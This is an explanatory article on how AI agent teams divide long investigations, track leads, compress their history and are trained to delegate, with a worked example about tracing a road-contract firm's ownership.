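# AI agent teams for long investigations: following many leads in parallel and writing reliable reports

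## What an agent team does when it investigates

An agent team is a group of AI programs that divides an open question among its members, gathers evidence on the parts in parallel and combines the findings into a report with citations. Every member runs on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Technology companies sell programs of this kind under the name "deep research", though some use a single agent instead of a team.

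A team that can follow many leads at once may still write a report that readers can't rely on. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed AI tools for scientific work up to June 2026 and found that AI can often produce plausible results faster than it can prove them correct.

Suppose a town has given its road contracts to one firm, and an agent team must find out who owns the firm and whether the owner has a tie to the official who awarded the contracts. The leads, meaning clues or open sub-questions that may be worth following, point to the company register, court files, property records and old news stories. No single source is likely to hold the whole answer. The register may list only another company as the shareholder, and the person behind that company may be named in a lawsuit from ten years ago.

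### From language model to agent

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. It also learns a good deal of general knowledge, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls parametric memory because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That memory probably covers how a company register works, but almost certainly not who owns a small road builder. Without access to the records, a model may still name an owner in a fluent, confident answer. A statement that nothing in the model's input supports is usually called a hallucination.

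Models read and write in tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough rule for English of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. Providers usually charge by the token, so the number of tokens an investigation uses gives a first estimate of its cost.

The context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at once, including its own answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and gives a maximum of one million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, for the company's larger models of mid-2026. An agent that opens page after page of court records can use up even that much. Accuracy and recall fall as the text grows, even before the window is full, an effect that Anthropic calls context rot. When the limit is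 near, the software can replace the history with a summary, but this risks losing details. In the road case, the lost detail might be a director's middle name that seemed trivial until the same name appeared on a property deed.

To look anything up, the model needs tools, such as a web search or a program that opens a page. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model writes a structured request (a tool call) that names the tool and supplies the inputs, for instance the words to search for. Other software, not the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the updated conversation and either makes another call or gives its answer.

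An agent is a language model working in this loop and choosing each step based on what the last one returned. In a fixed workflow, a programmer sets the steps in advance. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* draws the same distinction. Agents suit investigations better than fixed workflows because nobody can list the right steps before the work begins. For example, no programmer could have written "search the property records for the director's sister" before a court file revealed that the director had a sister. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives this unpredictability as the main argument for using agents in research.

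### The usual shape of a team

Each agent in a team has its own context window. A single agent searching the register, court records, property records and newspapers in turn would have to fit everything it read into one window, and what it found first could influence its later searches.

*AgentWeave* (2026), a paper on running agent systems efficiently, describes the usual arrangement. A coordinator reads the question, breaks it into sub-questions and starts a subagent for each one, giving it a written task called a brief. Each subagent searches, reads what it finds, refines its search if necessary and summarises the evidence. A final agent, the writer, merges the summaries, removes repetition, deals with inconsistent evidence and produces the cited answer. Developers also use other names for these roles. The coordinator is often called the "lead agent", "main agent" or "orchestrator". In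 *LawCompass* (2026), a legal research system, a planner sends subtasks to parallel "executors", whose results go to a "synthesis agent".

Many teams do more than one round of research. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (Câmara, Slot and Zavrel, 2026) describes a system in which a coordinator writes a list of tasks, each with a search query and a note of what to look for. Several readers go through the retrieved documents in parallel batches and pull out relevant snippets, and an aggregator condenses the snippets into a short report for each task. Each snippet has an identifier computed from its source's web address, so that the agent writing the final report can turn it into a reference. The coordinator then compares what the team has covered with what is missing, and either issues new tasks or calls the writer. The second round matters a great deal in the road case,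 because the coordinator can't assign a subagent to trace a holding company until an earlier subagent has found that the company exists.

Variants of this arrangement remove one weakness but introduce another. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a system in which several planners first explore the sources and agree on an outline. Each researcher then investigates and writes one section, which avoids condensing the evidence into a summary for a separate writer, and editors reconcile the finished sections. But the outline stays fixed once the section research starts, so a researcher who finds a second suspicious contract can pursue it only within the assigned section and cannot open a new line of inquiry for the whole team.

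Teams of this kind grew out of single agents that alternated between searching and reasoning. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* traces this pattern to two projects, WebGPT (2021) and ReAct (2022). Later programs were built to write long texts. According to *ViDR* (2026), STORM produced Wikipedia-style articles by simulating conversations from several perspectives, and open-source projects such as GPT Researcher split a query into sub-questions and searched the web for them in parallel. The first widely known commercial versions were Google's Gemini Deep Research, released in 2024, and OpenAI's deep research product, released in 2025. In June 2025 Anthropic described a Research feature in which a coordinator starts subagents that search simultaneously. By 2026 the division into planner, parallel researchers and writer was common enough that open-source releases such as NVIDIA's AI-Q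 included it.

### Finding an answer and writing a report

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of task. A deep search task has one answer, however hard it is to find, as in "Who is the majority shareholder of the firm?" A deep research task, such as "Is the owner tied to the official?", calls for an account of several documents, how they fit together and how far they can be trusted. Usage varies. *AgentWeave*, for example, applies the name "DeepSearch" to a team that writes structured reports.

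In Yu and colleagues' model both tasks need only three actions: search the web, fetch a page, stop. A deep search agent repeats the first two until it can name the fact and the evidence for it. A deep research agent uses them to build up a pool of documents, D, from which it writes a report, r, in answer to the question, q. The report then has to meet three conditions together:

- factual grounding, G(r, D): the documents support what the report states;
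- cross-source consistency, C(r, D): the report handles its sources so that they fit together, or reconciles them where they conflict;
- completeness, U(r, q): the report covers what the question asked.

Doing well on one of these does not make up for failing another. A report that quotes the register accurately but never mentions the official is grounded but useless. Grounding and consistency also don't catch errors in the documents that the agents collected, because they only compare the report with those documents. If the register entry is three years out of date and no agent fetched a newer filing, a report can pass both checks and still name the wrong owner.

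Agents also make different errors in deep search and deep research. Yu and colleagues listed the errors for each separately, using traces (full records of what the agents read, wrote and did). In deep search, agents rely on snippets in search results without opening the page, stop too early, or spend many steps on an unproductive lead. In deep research, they pass over contradictions between sources, fill gaps in the evidence with what the model learned in training, or drift from the original question as they gather more material. The research errors are harder for a reader to notice because a well-written paragraph can hide all of them.

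Researchers therefore test search and report writing separately. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) uses BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts, for deep search and DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, for report writing. A high BrowseComp score is evidence that an agent can find information, but little evidence that it can write a sound report on what it found.

### What makes a task long-horizon

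Developers call investigations of this sort long-horizon tasks, but they disagree about what the term means. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions between its start and its completion. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls a task long-horizon if its result depends on the agent keeping track of its state from step to step, respecting the links between steps or recovering when something goes wrong. State is whatever the agent has to carry forward for the next step to make sense. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) defines it as the requirements to satisfy, the actions already completed, the artifacts produced (such as files or drafts) and the facts discovered.

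Dependence is a better guide for investigations than the length of a run, which often reflects the agent's own mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. *The Horizon Gap* avoids this problem by treating the horizon as a property of the task, not of any one attempt at it. This doesn't settle how many steps count as long, and *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) argues that no universal definition will work. Agents that control a body in a physical or simulated space can fail after a few actions, while web agents handle a similar number well.

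An example run from Wang and colleagues shows how little can be learned from the number of actions alone. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that no reply had come. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but only renaming the account and sending the message changed anything outside the agent. The agent kept a false belief about whom it had asked and never checked it.

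Small errors also add up when each step builds on the one before. Suppose an investigation has 100 steps that must all go right, each has an independent 99 per cent chance of doing so, and no one repairs mistakes. It then succeeds about 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100). Real runs are less simple because agents can notice errors and recover, which is why the definition includes recovery. In the road case, if a subagent confuses the firm's director with another man of the same name, every later search looks for the wrong person, and further steps only collect more information about him.

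A bigger context window does not remove the difficulty. *The Horizon Gap* notes that a long-horizon task can need little context at any one moment if the surrounding software keeps summarising or discarding earlier material. The team then depends on the software to keep the right information.

### The abilities an investigation needs

The road case requires seven abilities: splitting the question, tracking leads, judging sources, connecting facts, merging findings, checking them and knowing when to stop. Anthropic's engineers studied how skilled people do research when they wrote instructions for their agents, and their account includes some of these abilities. The error lists of Yu and colleagues include failures in many of them.

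The team first divides the investigation among subagents. Dividing it by question may work better than dividing it by type of record, since separate questions can draw on the same records. For example, inquiries into the ownership of the firm and the private life of the official both use the property records. While the subagents work, the team has to track which leads it has followed, which came to nothing, and which are waiting for a fact that another subagent may already have. When one subagent finds a holding company's name in the register, the team should search for it in the court files, which can't happen if the name stays in that subagent's context window.

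Agents judging a source need to check whether it is current and independent, as well as whether it is official. A register entry may be genuine but out of date, and five news stories may all repeat one anonymous claim. Connecting facts is harder, because the answer may not appear in any single document. For example, a deed may list the official's brother-in-law as co-owner of a house, while a court file names the other owner as a director of the holding company. To find the link, the team has to compare the two documents and confirm that the names refer to the same people.

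The team then merges the findings into one text, cutting repetition. The merged text must keep any doubt the subagents expressed. If one wrote that the two men "may be" business partners, the report should not say that they are. Checking is a separate job, and some teams give it to a verifier, an agent or program that examines a result before anyone passes it on. In the road case, a verifier would open the deed again and check whether it bears the name in the report.

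A team can stop too early or too late. It may find the shareholder in the register and stop there, never learning that he holds the shares for someone else. Or it may spend days researching the official's distant cousins. Sometimes the available records can't settle whether the owner is tied to the official. The report should then name the owner, list what the team searched for a tie, and leave that part of the question open.

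## How the coordinator divides the work

A poor split of the question is hard to repair later, because each subagent looks only for what its brief describes. In June 2025, Anthropic's engineers explained in detail how the coordinator in the company's Research feature divides the work, and why early versions delegated badly. On the company's internal test, the feature's team of agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%.

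### One cycle, step by step

The coordinator first plans the work by assessing which tools suit the question, how hard it is, how many subagents it needs and what each should do. It writes out this reasoning before acting, a step Anthropic calls extended thinking. In Anthropic's tests, agents that did this followed instructions better and worked more efficiently.

Next, the coordinator saves the plan outside its context window. The software behind Research cut text from the conversation once it passed 200,000 tokens, and that text could have included the plan. Without the plan, the coordinator would not know why it had asked subagents for their reports. Some models now have much larger windows, but a saved plan still helps when the software replaces old text with a summary.

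The coordinator then writes a brief for each subagent and starts three to five of them at once. Anthropic instructs agents to begin with short, broad queries and then narrow down, because they otherwise tend to write long, specific queries that return few results. In the road case, the firm's name alone is a better first query than a sentence naming the firm, the official, the contract and the year.

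When all the subagents have reported, the coordinator either starts another round, changing its strategy if necessary, or stops. After it stops, a separate agent adds the citations.

In the road case, the second round would investigate the holding company found in the first. Because the purpose recorded in the saved plan is to find a tie to the official, the new briefs should cover the people behind the company and leave out its trading history.

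### What a good brief contains

At first Anthropic let the coordinator write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. None of them covered anything outside those two topics. The subagents couldn't fix the overlap or the gaps themselves because they couldn't coordinate with each other.

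Anthropic concluded that a brief needs four things. In the road case they might read as follows:

- an objective: "Find out who controls the holding company named in the register."
- an output format: "List each director, the dates of appointment and the document that gives the name."
- guidance on tools and sources: "Use the register and the court files before news stories."
- clear boundaries: "Leave out the official's property, which another subagent is covering."

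A subagent can fail completely without guidance on which tools to use. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that searches the web for information that exists only in a company's Slack messages.

A brief also has to include what the team already knows. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, LEAD-RL, in which each brief contains a limited objective, the relevant evidence so far and the conditions the answer still has to meet. The subagent can then start work without reading the coordinator's whole history.

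In one of their example runs, the question asked for the total number of extras (runs not credited to any batter) in an unnamed cricket match from the 1980s. The clues included a rare kind of dismissal, three players out without scoring (ducks) and three run out. The coordinator used the rare dismissal to narrow the search to five international matches. It then gave each of five subagents one match and the same checklist: find the scorecard, count the ducks and run-outs, check who won the toss and the game, identify the player of the match and add up the extras. Four matches failed the checklist. The coordinator rechecked the remaining scorecard itself and added its extras, 20 and 14, to get 34.

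None of the subagents had to solve the puzzle, and the shared checklist made their reports easy to compare. But the split worked only if the coordinator's list of five possible matches included the right one. Otherwise, even good reports would only have ruled out all five, and the team would have needed another round. Wu and colleagues chose this run because it succeeded, so it illustrates good delegation but doesn't show how common it is.

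Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, from January 2026, recommends dividing work by the information it requires and warns against dividing it by type of activity. Different agents can research market trends in Asia and Europe because neither agent needs what the other is reading. One agent should plan, carry out and test the same piece of work, because every handover loses some of the reasoning behind earlier choices. In one experiment, Anthropic gave software agents the roles of planner, implementer, tester and reviewer, and they used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

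By this rule, it would be a mistake to divide the road case by having one subagent collect property deeds and another interpret them. Separate inquiries into the firm and the official work better, but they aren't fully independent because the answer depends on comparing their findings. The coordinator has to make that comparison itself or give it to a later subagent that receives both sets of findings.

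### Matching effort to difficulty

Early versions of Research started as many as fifty subagents for simple queries. Agents also searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist and distracted each other with constant updates. Anthropic found that agents are poor at judging how much effort a task deserves, so its engineers wrote rules into the coordinator's instructions.

| Kind of question | Agents | Tool calls for each agent |
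|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| Direct comparison | 2 to 4 subagents | 10 to 15 |
| Complex research | More than 10 subagents, with clearly divided duties | No figure given |

A comparison can therefore take 20 to 60 tool calls, compared with at most ten for a simple fact. The difference matters because agent teams used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat in Anthropic's data.

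These are rules of thumb from one product, and they only work if the coordinator can tell how hard a question is before anyone has looked into it. "Who owns the road firm?" appears to need one agent and a handful of calls, but it takes more work if the register names a holding company. Working in rounds reduces the risk of misjudging a question, because the coordinator can start with a small team and add subagents once it knows what they are needed for.

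### Four team layouts

A coordinator with subagents is only one way to organise a team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares four team layouts against a single agent, using the same tools, instructions and computing budget for each. The layouts differ in which agents can message each other. Kim and colleagues measure overhead by dividing the extra turns a team needs by the number of turns a single agent takes.

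| Layout | Who exchanges messages | How the team reaches its answer | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent reports to an aggregator, and agents have no contact with each other | The aggregator joins the results without comparing them | 58% |
| Centralised | The coordinator and each subagent | The coordinator directs one or more rounds and combines the results | 285% |
| Decentralised | Every agent and every other agent | The agents debate in rounds until they reach a consensus | 263% |
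| Hybrid | The coordinator and each subagent, plus some subagents among themselves | The coordinator combines the results after subagents have exchanged findings | 515% |

An overhead of 285% means a centralised team takes nearly four times as many turns as one agent. Kim and colleagues measured this across several kinds of task, including software engineering and planning in the game Minecraft, so the figures are only a rough guide to how many turns an investigation would take.

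Most of the difference comes from the number of rounds. If *n* agents each take up to *k* steps, an independent team makes roughly *n* × *k* calls to the language model. A centralised team repeats this in each of its *r* rounds, for roughly *r* × *n* × *k* calls plus the coordinator's own. With four subagents and ten steps each, an independent team makes about 40 calls, and a centralised team that does two rounds makes about 80 plus the coordinator's.

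The extra calls let subagents share information. Suppose the subagent searching the company register finds the name of a holding company that the subagent searching the court files needs. In an independent team, the second subagent never receives the name. In a centralised team, the first reports it to the coordinator, who can include it in a brief for the next round. In a decentralised or hybrid team, the first subagent may be able to send it directly to the second, but agents then spend part of their effort reading messages unrelated to their own task.

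Anthropic's Research is a centralised team, and *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of delegation, describes the same pattern in many programming tools, such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. A main agent sends out subagents in "waves", each subagent with a restricted set of tools. A session may have several waves, or none if the main agent does everything itself.

### Waiting for the slowest subagent

The coordinator in Research waited for every subagent in a set to finish before doing anything else. Anthropic called this a weakness. The coordinator couldn't redirect a subagent that had gone astray, and one slow search could hold up the whole team.

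Wu and colleagues measure the effect with three quantities based on steps, where a step is one tool call. *M* is the number of steps the coordinator takes, and starting a batch of subagents counts as one step. *N*(*g*, *i*) is the number of steps subagent *i* in batch *g* takes, not counting the delivery of its report.

- Sequential cost: C_seq = M + Σ_g Σ_i N(g, i). This is all the work added together, as if the agents had taken turns.
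- Critical-path cost: C_crit = M + Σ_g max_i N(g, i). Only the longest branch in each batch counts, because the others run alongside it.
- Speedup: S = C_seq / C_crit.

If a coordinator needs 6 steps and starts four subagents that need 10, 12, 15 and 40 steps, running everything in sequence takes 6 + 10 + 12 + 15 + 40 = 83 steps. With the subagents running in parallel, the critical path is 6 + 40 = 46 steps. The speedup is only 83 / 46, or about 1.8, because three subagents finish early and the coordinator has to wait for the fourth.

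If the coordinator splits the longest branch into two of 20 steps each, running all the work in sequence still takes 83 steps, but the critical path shortens to 6 + 20 = 26 steps and the speedup rises to about 3.2. This assumes that the two halves share no work. If each half needs 5 extra steps to read the same background, the critical path is 31 steps and the speedup is 3.0, still a large improvement.

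A high speedup can also come from wasted work. Suppose the coordinator adds a fifth subagent to the original four, and it repeats the 40-step branch. The sequential cost rises to 123 and the critical-path cost stays at 46, so the speedup rises from 1.8 to 2.7, although the team finishes no earlier and learns nothing new. Wu and colleagues therefore interpret the speedup together with accuracy, critical-path cost and total tokens.

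Rounds limit how much parallel work can speed up an investigation. When a batch has to wait for an earlier one, as with the holding company, the longest branches of both are added together. If every lead depended on the one before, each batch would contain a single subagent and the speedup would be exactly 1. Wu and colleagues ran five models in the same team set-up on BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts, and got speedups between 1.39 and 1.71.

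The measure leaves out differences in tool response times, and it compares a team with the same work done one step at a time. That comparison helps to explain two statements from Anthropic that seem to conflict. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that parallel subagents and parallel tool calls cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries. In 2026 it wrote that teams often take longer overall than a single agent, and that the main benefit of parallel work is thoroughness. Both can be true because a team usually does more work in total. In the example above, a single agent that settled for an answer after 40 steps would finish before the team with its critical path of 46.

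Developers have since tried to give the coordinator less control over the schedule. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) presents *PORCHESTRA*, a system in which a subagent can pause mid-task and hand control back to the coordinator when it needs a change to its working set-up, then continue once the coordinator responds. In the road case, a subagent that found the court files were listed under an older name of the firm could get help without first finishing a hopeless search.

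Anthropic took another approach in May 2026 with dynamic workflows, a feature of its programming tool Claude Code. Claude writes a script for the task, and the script runs many subagents in the background while the user continues the session. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic launches dynamic workflows in Claude Code* that one session can run tens to hundreds of subagents in parallel. Anthropic recommends the feature for tasks that need more agents than one conversation can coordinate, such as a research question whose sources need checking against each other. The script also records how Claude divided the work, and a person can read it and run it again.

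### From written rules to trained delegation

Anthropic's engineers improved delegation mainly by rewriting instructions by hand. This is slow, and small changes to the coordinator's instructions could alter the subagents' behaviour unpredictably. Câmara and colleagues automated the rewriting with a program that ran their team of agents on practice questions, scored the answers, and used the scores and traces to revise one agent's instructions at a time.

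With one-line instructions for each agent, the team scored 0.513 out of 1. Instructions that experts had refined for more than a year raised the score to 0.667, and the best automatic method, starting from the one-line versions, raised it to 0.705. A general-purpose tool from OpenAI, without access to the scores or traces, scored only 0.583. The test had 50 questions, all in computer science, and the same small model served as agent, optimiser and judge. The gap between 0.667 and 0.705 may not hold elsewhere, but the improvement over one-line instructions is large.

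Other developers change the model itself through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and training adjusts its parameters to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. With a team, it is hard to decide how much credit each agent should get, because individual subagents can do well or badly whether or not the final answer is correct.

#### Training only the coordinator

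*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, avoids the difficulty by training only the coordinator. The subagents run on earlier, fixed versions of the model, and training treats their reports as part of the environment, much like search results. Moonshot AI first trained the coordinator with small subagents to save computing power, then moved to larger ones.

The reward for an answer *y* to a task *x* has three parts:

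r(x, y) = λ1 · r_parallel + λ2 · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

The first term rewards the coordinator for starting subagents. Without it, coordinators tended to do everything with a single agent even though they could delegate, which Moonshot AI calls serial collapse. But this reward can encourage the coordinator to start many subagents without dividing the work sensibly, so the middle term rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The last term scores the quality of the final result. During training, the weights λ1 and λ2 shrink to zero, so that by the end only the last term counts.

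Moonshot AI also limited the number of critical steps in each run, a measure that Wu and colleagues later adapted for their critical-path cost. Extra subagents therefore did little to help the coordinator unless they shortened the longest branch. The training tasks included wide searches over many independent sources and deep searches with several lines of reasoning. Moonshot AI did not tell the coordinator to work in parallel on these tasks, but a single agent would have struggled to finish them within its step limit.

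The resulting "agent swarm" can direct up to 100 subagents over up to 1,500 steps, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* announcement. On wide searches, the swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of the right items a system finds with the share of its items that are right, was 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for the single agent. These are the company's own figures, and they compare a trained team with a single agent, so they don't separate the effect of the training from the effect of having a team.

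*E³-Orch* (2026) also trains the coordinator alone, but rewards it for low cost and for complete, workable plans as well as for results.

#### Training the whole team

Wu and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese company Ant Group, object that fixed subagents can't adapt to the coordinator. These subagents may also behave differently from those in the finished product if the developer uses the newly trained model as both coordinator and subagent. LEAD-RL trains a single model for both roles at once.

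For each question, the team makes four complete attempts. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training program calculates each attempt's advantage, *A*, by subtracting the average of the four rewards from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the four rewards. If two attempts succeed and two fail, the successes have an advantage of +1 and the failures −1. The training program uses this number directly to train the coordinator. The simplest approach, called shared credit, would use the same number for every subagent.

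LEAD-RL first has a separate model judge each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. The judge sees the question, the correct answer, the brief, the report and the evidence that the subagent's tools returned, but not the team's final answer. A helpful report supplies supported information that advances the search, for instance by ruling out a plausible candidate. A harmful one makes a confident claim that would lead the team astray. If a subagent merely guesses the correct answer without evidence, its report is neutral. The judge's label *c* then decides how much of the advantage the subagent receives:

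- helpful: g(c, A) = max(A, 0)
- neutral: g(c, A) = A
- harmful: g(c, A) = min(A, 0)

In the road case, a subagent might confuse the director with another man of the same name and report the mistake as fact. If the coordinator notices and the team still gives the right answer, *A* = +1. Shared credit would then reward the subagent and make such reports more likely. Under LEAD-RL, the report counts as harmful, so the subagent's credit is min(+1, 0) = 0.

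In another attempt, a subagent correctly shows that a suspected owner sold his shares years ago. The coordinator ignores the report and names him as the owner anyway, so *A* = −1. Shared credit would discourage the subagent from doing good work. LEAD-RL counts the report as helpful, so the subagent receives max(−1, 0) = 0 and isn't penalized for the coordinator's mistake. A harmful report in a failed attempt still receives −1, and a helpful report in a successful attempt receives +1. The program then scales the values down so that large teams don't dominate the training.

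The method needs a correct answer to give the judge, so it suits deep search but not deep research, which has no answer key. Training a team to delegate for open-ended reports would require another way to judge the subagents' work.

Wu and colleagues compared LEAD-RL with two other reinforcement learning methods on BrowseComp. All three started from the same model, which had been trained only on example runs.

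| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical-path steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% | 403.37 |
| Coordinator only | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% | 421.76 |
| Both roles, shared credit | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% | 323.30 |
| LEAD-RL | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% | 244.22 |

LEAD-RL was 2.49 percentage points more accurate than shared credit, and its critical path was 24.5% shorter. Its accuracy gain over the starting model was smaller, at about one point, because the other two methods made the model worse. The saving in steps is more impressive, since the critical path became 39.5% shorter than the starting model's even though LEAD-RL never rewarded the team for being quick. Wu and colleagues suggest that better reports meant the coordinator needed fewer further searches to correct mistakes, but they didn't measure this directly.

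The poor result for training only the coordinator doesn't refute Moonshot AI's approach, because Wu and colleagues used a different model and left out the extra rewards for parallel work. The share of helpful reports should also be read with some caution, because DeepSeek V4 Pro both labelled reports during training and judged the final runs. Even by its labels, more than half of the trained subagents' reports were neutral, a category that includes duplicated work and unproductive searches.

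Before training, subagents did not help Ling-3-Flash, the model Wu and colleagues started from. It answered 59.0% of the BrowseComp questions correctly alone and 58.0% with subagents. After full training, including the example runs, it scored 66.5% alone and 73.5% with subagents, and the trained team used only slightly more tokens than the untrained one.

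## How a team tracks leads, connects facts and decides to stop

Tracking leads is hard because the full record of an investigation soon becomes too long for any one agent to read. *Argus* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes runs in which the subagents used 25.6 million tokens on a single question, more than 25 times the capacity of a one-million-token context window. The team has to summarise or drop most of this, often before it can tell which details matter.

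### What a summary loses

Developers usually shorten an agent's history by compaction, in which a language model summarises the history and the agent continues from the summary alone. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), this removes 90 to 99% of the tokens, and two summaries of the same history may keep different information. The software can store the full history elsewhere, but *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model no longer receives whatever the summary left out.

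A long run goes through compaction several times, and each time the model writes a new summary from the previous one and the history since then (*Prune the Summary, Not the History*, 2026). Later summaries can't restore a detail that the first one omitted, and they may copy its mistakes. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that these mistakes can't be detected from the summary alone.

*KVMem* (2026) shows why better summaries can't remove the risk entirely. If two different histories produce the same summary, the summary alone isn't enough to answer any later question that depends on the difference between them. In the road case, a court file might give the director's name as Paul Anselm Brandt or as Paul Otto Brandt. If the summary gives only "Paul Brandt", no model can tell from it whether he is the Paul Anselm Brandt who signed a deed. To prevent this, the summariser would have had to know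 in advance that the middle name would matter.

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much compressing an agent's history hurts its performance on 200 tasks in web search, programming and office work. The researchers chose tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three, and interrupted one successful run of each after 25, 50 or 75% of its steps. One of twelve models then compressed the history to a tenth of its length. The original agent resumed from the compressed version and could take only as many further steps as the successful run had needed. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5.

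| Point of interruption | Search tasks completed | Programming tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% |

A late interruption sets back a search agent more than a programming agent because most of the search agent's progress exists only in its history, while the programming agent's changes to files survive. When Chen and colleagues removed both the history and the summary at the 75% point, the agent still completed 71.9% of the programming tasks from the half-finished files, compared with 15.6% from the original files. An investigating team might keep some of its progress in the same way by writing findings to shared files as it works, though the experiment didn't test this.

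In the failed runs, agents repeated finished work more often when the summary had left out something critical. In other failed runs, the summary presented a tentative idea as settled, an error that appeared in 56.7% of the runs that ended early with a failure and 46.0% of those that ran out of steps. An investigator who reads "Brandt owns the holding company" has less reason to keep looking than one who reads "Brandt may own it".

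Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, found much smaller losses. Their agents summarised their history whenever it reached a set length, between 6,000 and 36,000 tokens. Across six sets of long tasks, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points compared with keeping the full history. For GPT 5.6 Sol, the range was −3.3 to +4.4.

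The difference probably comes from the test conditions. Chen and colleagues limited every summary to a tenth of the original length and gave the agent no spare steps to look things up again. They also kept only tasks that the agent had completed three times in a row, so some of the failures would have happened on a fourth attempt even without compression. Belcak and colleagues didn't limit their agents to the length of an earlier run. But only one of their six test sets, with questions that draw on 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles, resembles an investigation, and none requires a report.

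Belcak and colleagues accept that some tasks require the history. An agent that sees a long series of coin tosses and must later report the result of one will eventually fail if it has only summaries. They propose keeping every message in a log and giving the agent a tool to search it. The agent could then recover Brandt's middle name, provided it suspects that the log contains something worth looking for.

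### Four kinds of shared record

Teams keep several kinds of records, often together. Anthropic's coordinator saves its plan, which preserves the purpose of the work but not its results. A task list, like the one in Câmara and colleagues' system, also records the status of each sub-question.

| Record | What it preserves | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Saved plan | The purpose and the intended steps | What the agents found |
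| Task list | Which sub-questions are finished, open or waiting for another | The evidence behind each answer |
| Summary | The main findings, in prose | Minor details, doubts and the reasons for a conclusion |
| Evidence graph | Each claim, with the sources for and against it | Anything that no agent entered as evidence or as a claim |

The quality of these records depends on what the subagents send back. In the system of Wu and colleagues, a subagent reports its findings, its citations and whatever remains uncertain. Before the coordinator receives the report, a verifier checks that it covers the brief and that the evidence supports it. The coordinator can then use the stated uncertainties to decide which leads to investigate next.

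### Argus and its evidence graph

Argus, a system from MiroMind AI, goes furthest in organising the record around evidence. Its coordinator, the "Navigator", maintains a graph (a set of points joined by links). Its subagents, the "Searchers", see neither the graph nor each other's work.

Some points in the graph are pieces of evidence, each with the web address it came from. Others are claims, such as a subagent's proposed answer. Zhang and colleagues define the graph as

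G = (E, C, A), with A ⊆ (E ∪ C) × C × {+1, −1}

where E is the evidence, C the claims and A the links. Every link runs from a piece of evidence or a claim to another claim, and has the value +1 if it supports that claim and −1 if it contradicts it. The coordinator enters each web page only once, so that ten subagents reading the same article don't make a claim look ten times as strong.

An investigation then proceeds as follows:

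1. The coordinator rewrites the question as one or more queries and gives each to a subagent, which searches, opens pages and returns its trace with an answer.
2. The coordinator adds the evidence and claims from each trace to the graph, and labels every claim as supported, contradicted or unverified. It weighs the evidence as a whole instead of applying a fixed count.
3. It examines the entire graph for gaps, writes a query for each one and sends out a new batch of subagents in parallel.
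4. It repeats the second and third steps until it judges the graph complete or has used up its allowance of subagents.
5. It clears its context window and writes the answer from the question and a short view of the graph.

The coordinator looks for three kinds of gap. In the road case, if only one court file names Brandt as the owner of the holding company, that claim is unverified, and the coordinator asks for an independent source. If the register shows that Brandt resigned as director but a news story calls him the current director, the claim is contradicted, and the coordinator asks for a document that can settle it. If the graph contains nothing about the official's relatives, part of the question has no claim, and the coordinator asks about them.

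An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how this can correct a confident wrong answer. The question asked who had received a "special mention" in the acknowledgments of a thesis submitted between 2018 and 2020. The clues included an award the thesis's author had won and a business newspaper's list that named the author's adviser. The first subagent's answer was Jesse Duroha, whose name had turned up alongside the award and a professor on the list. The coordinator noticed that the graph contained nothing about the date of the thesis. It sent out three queries, including one to check whether any other student fitted the clues.

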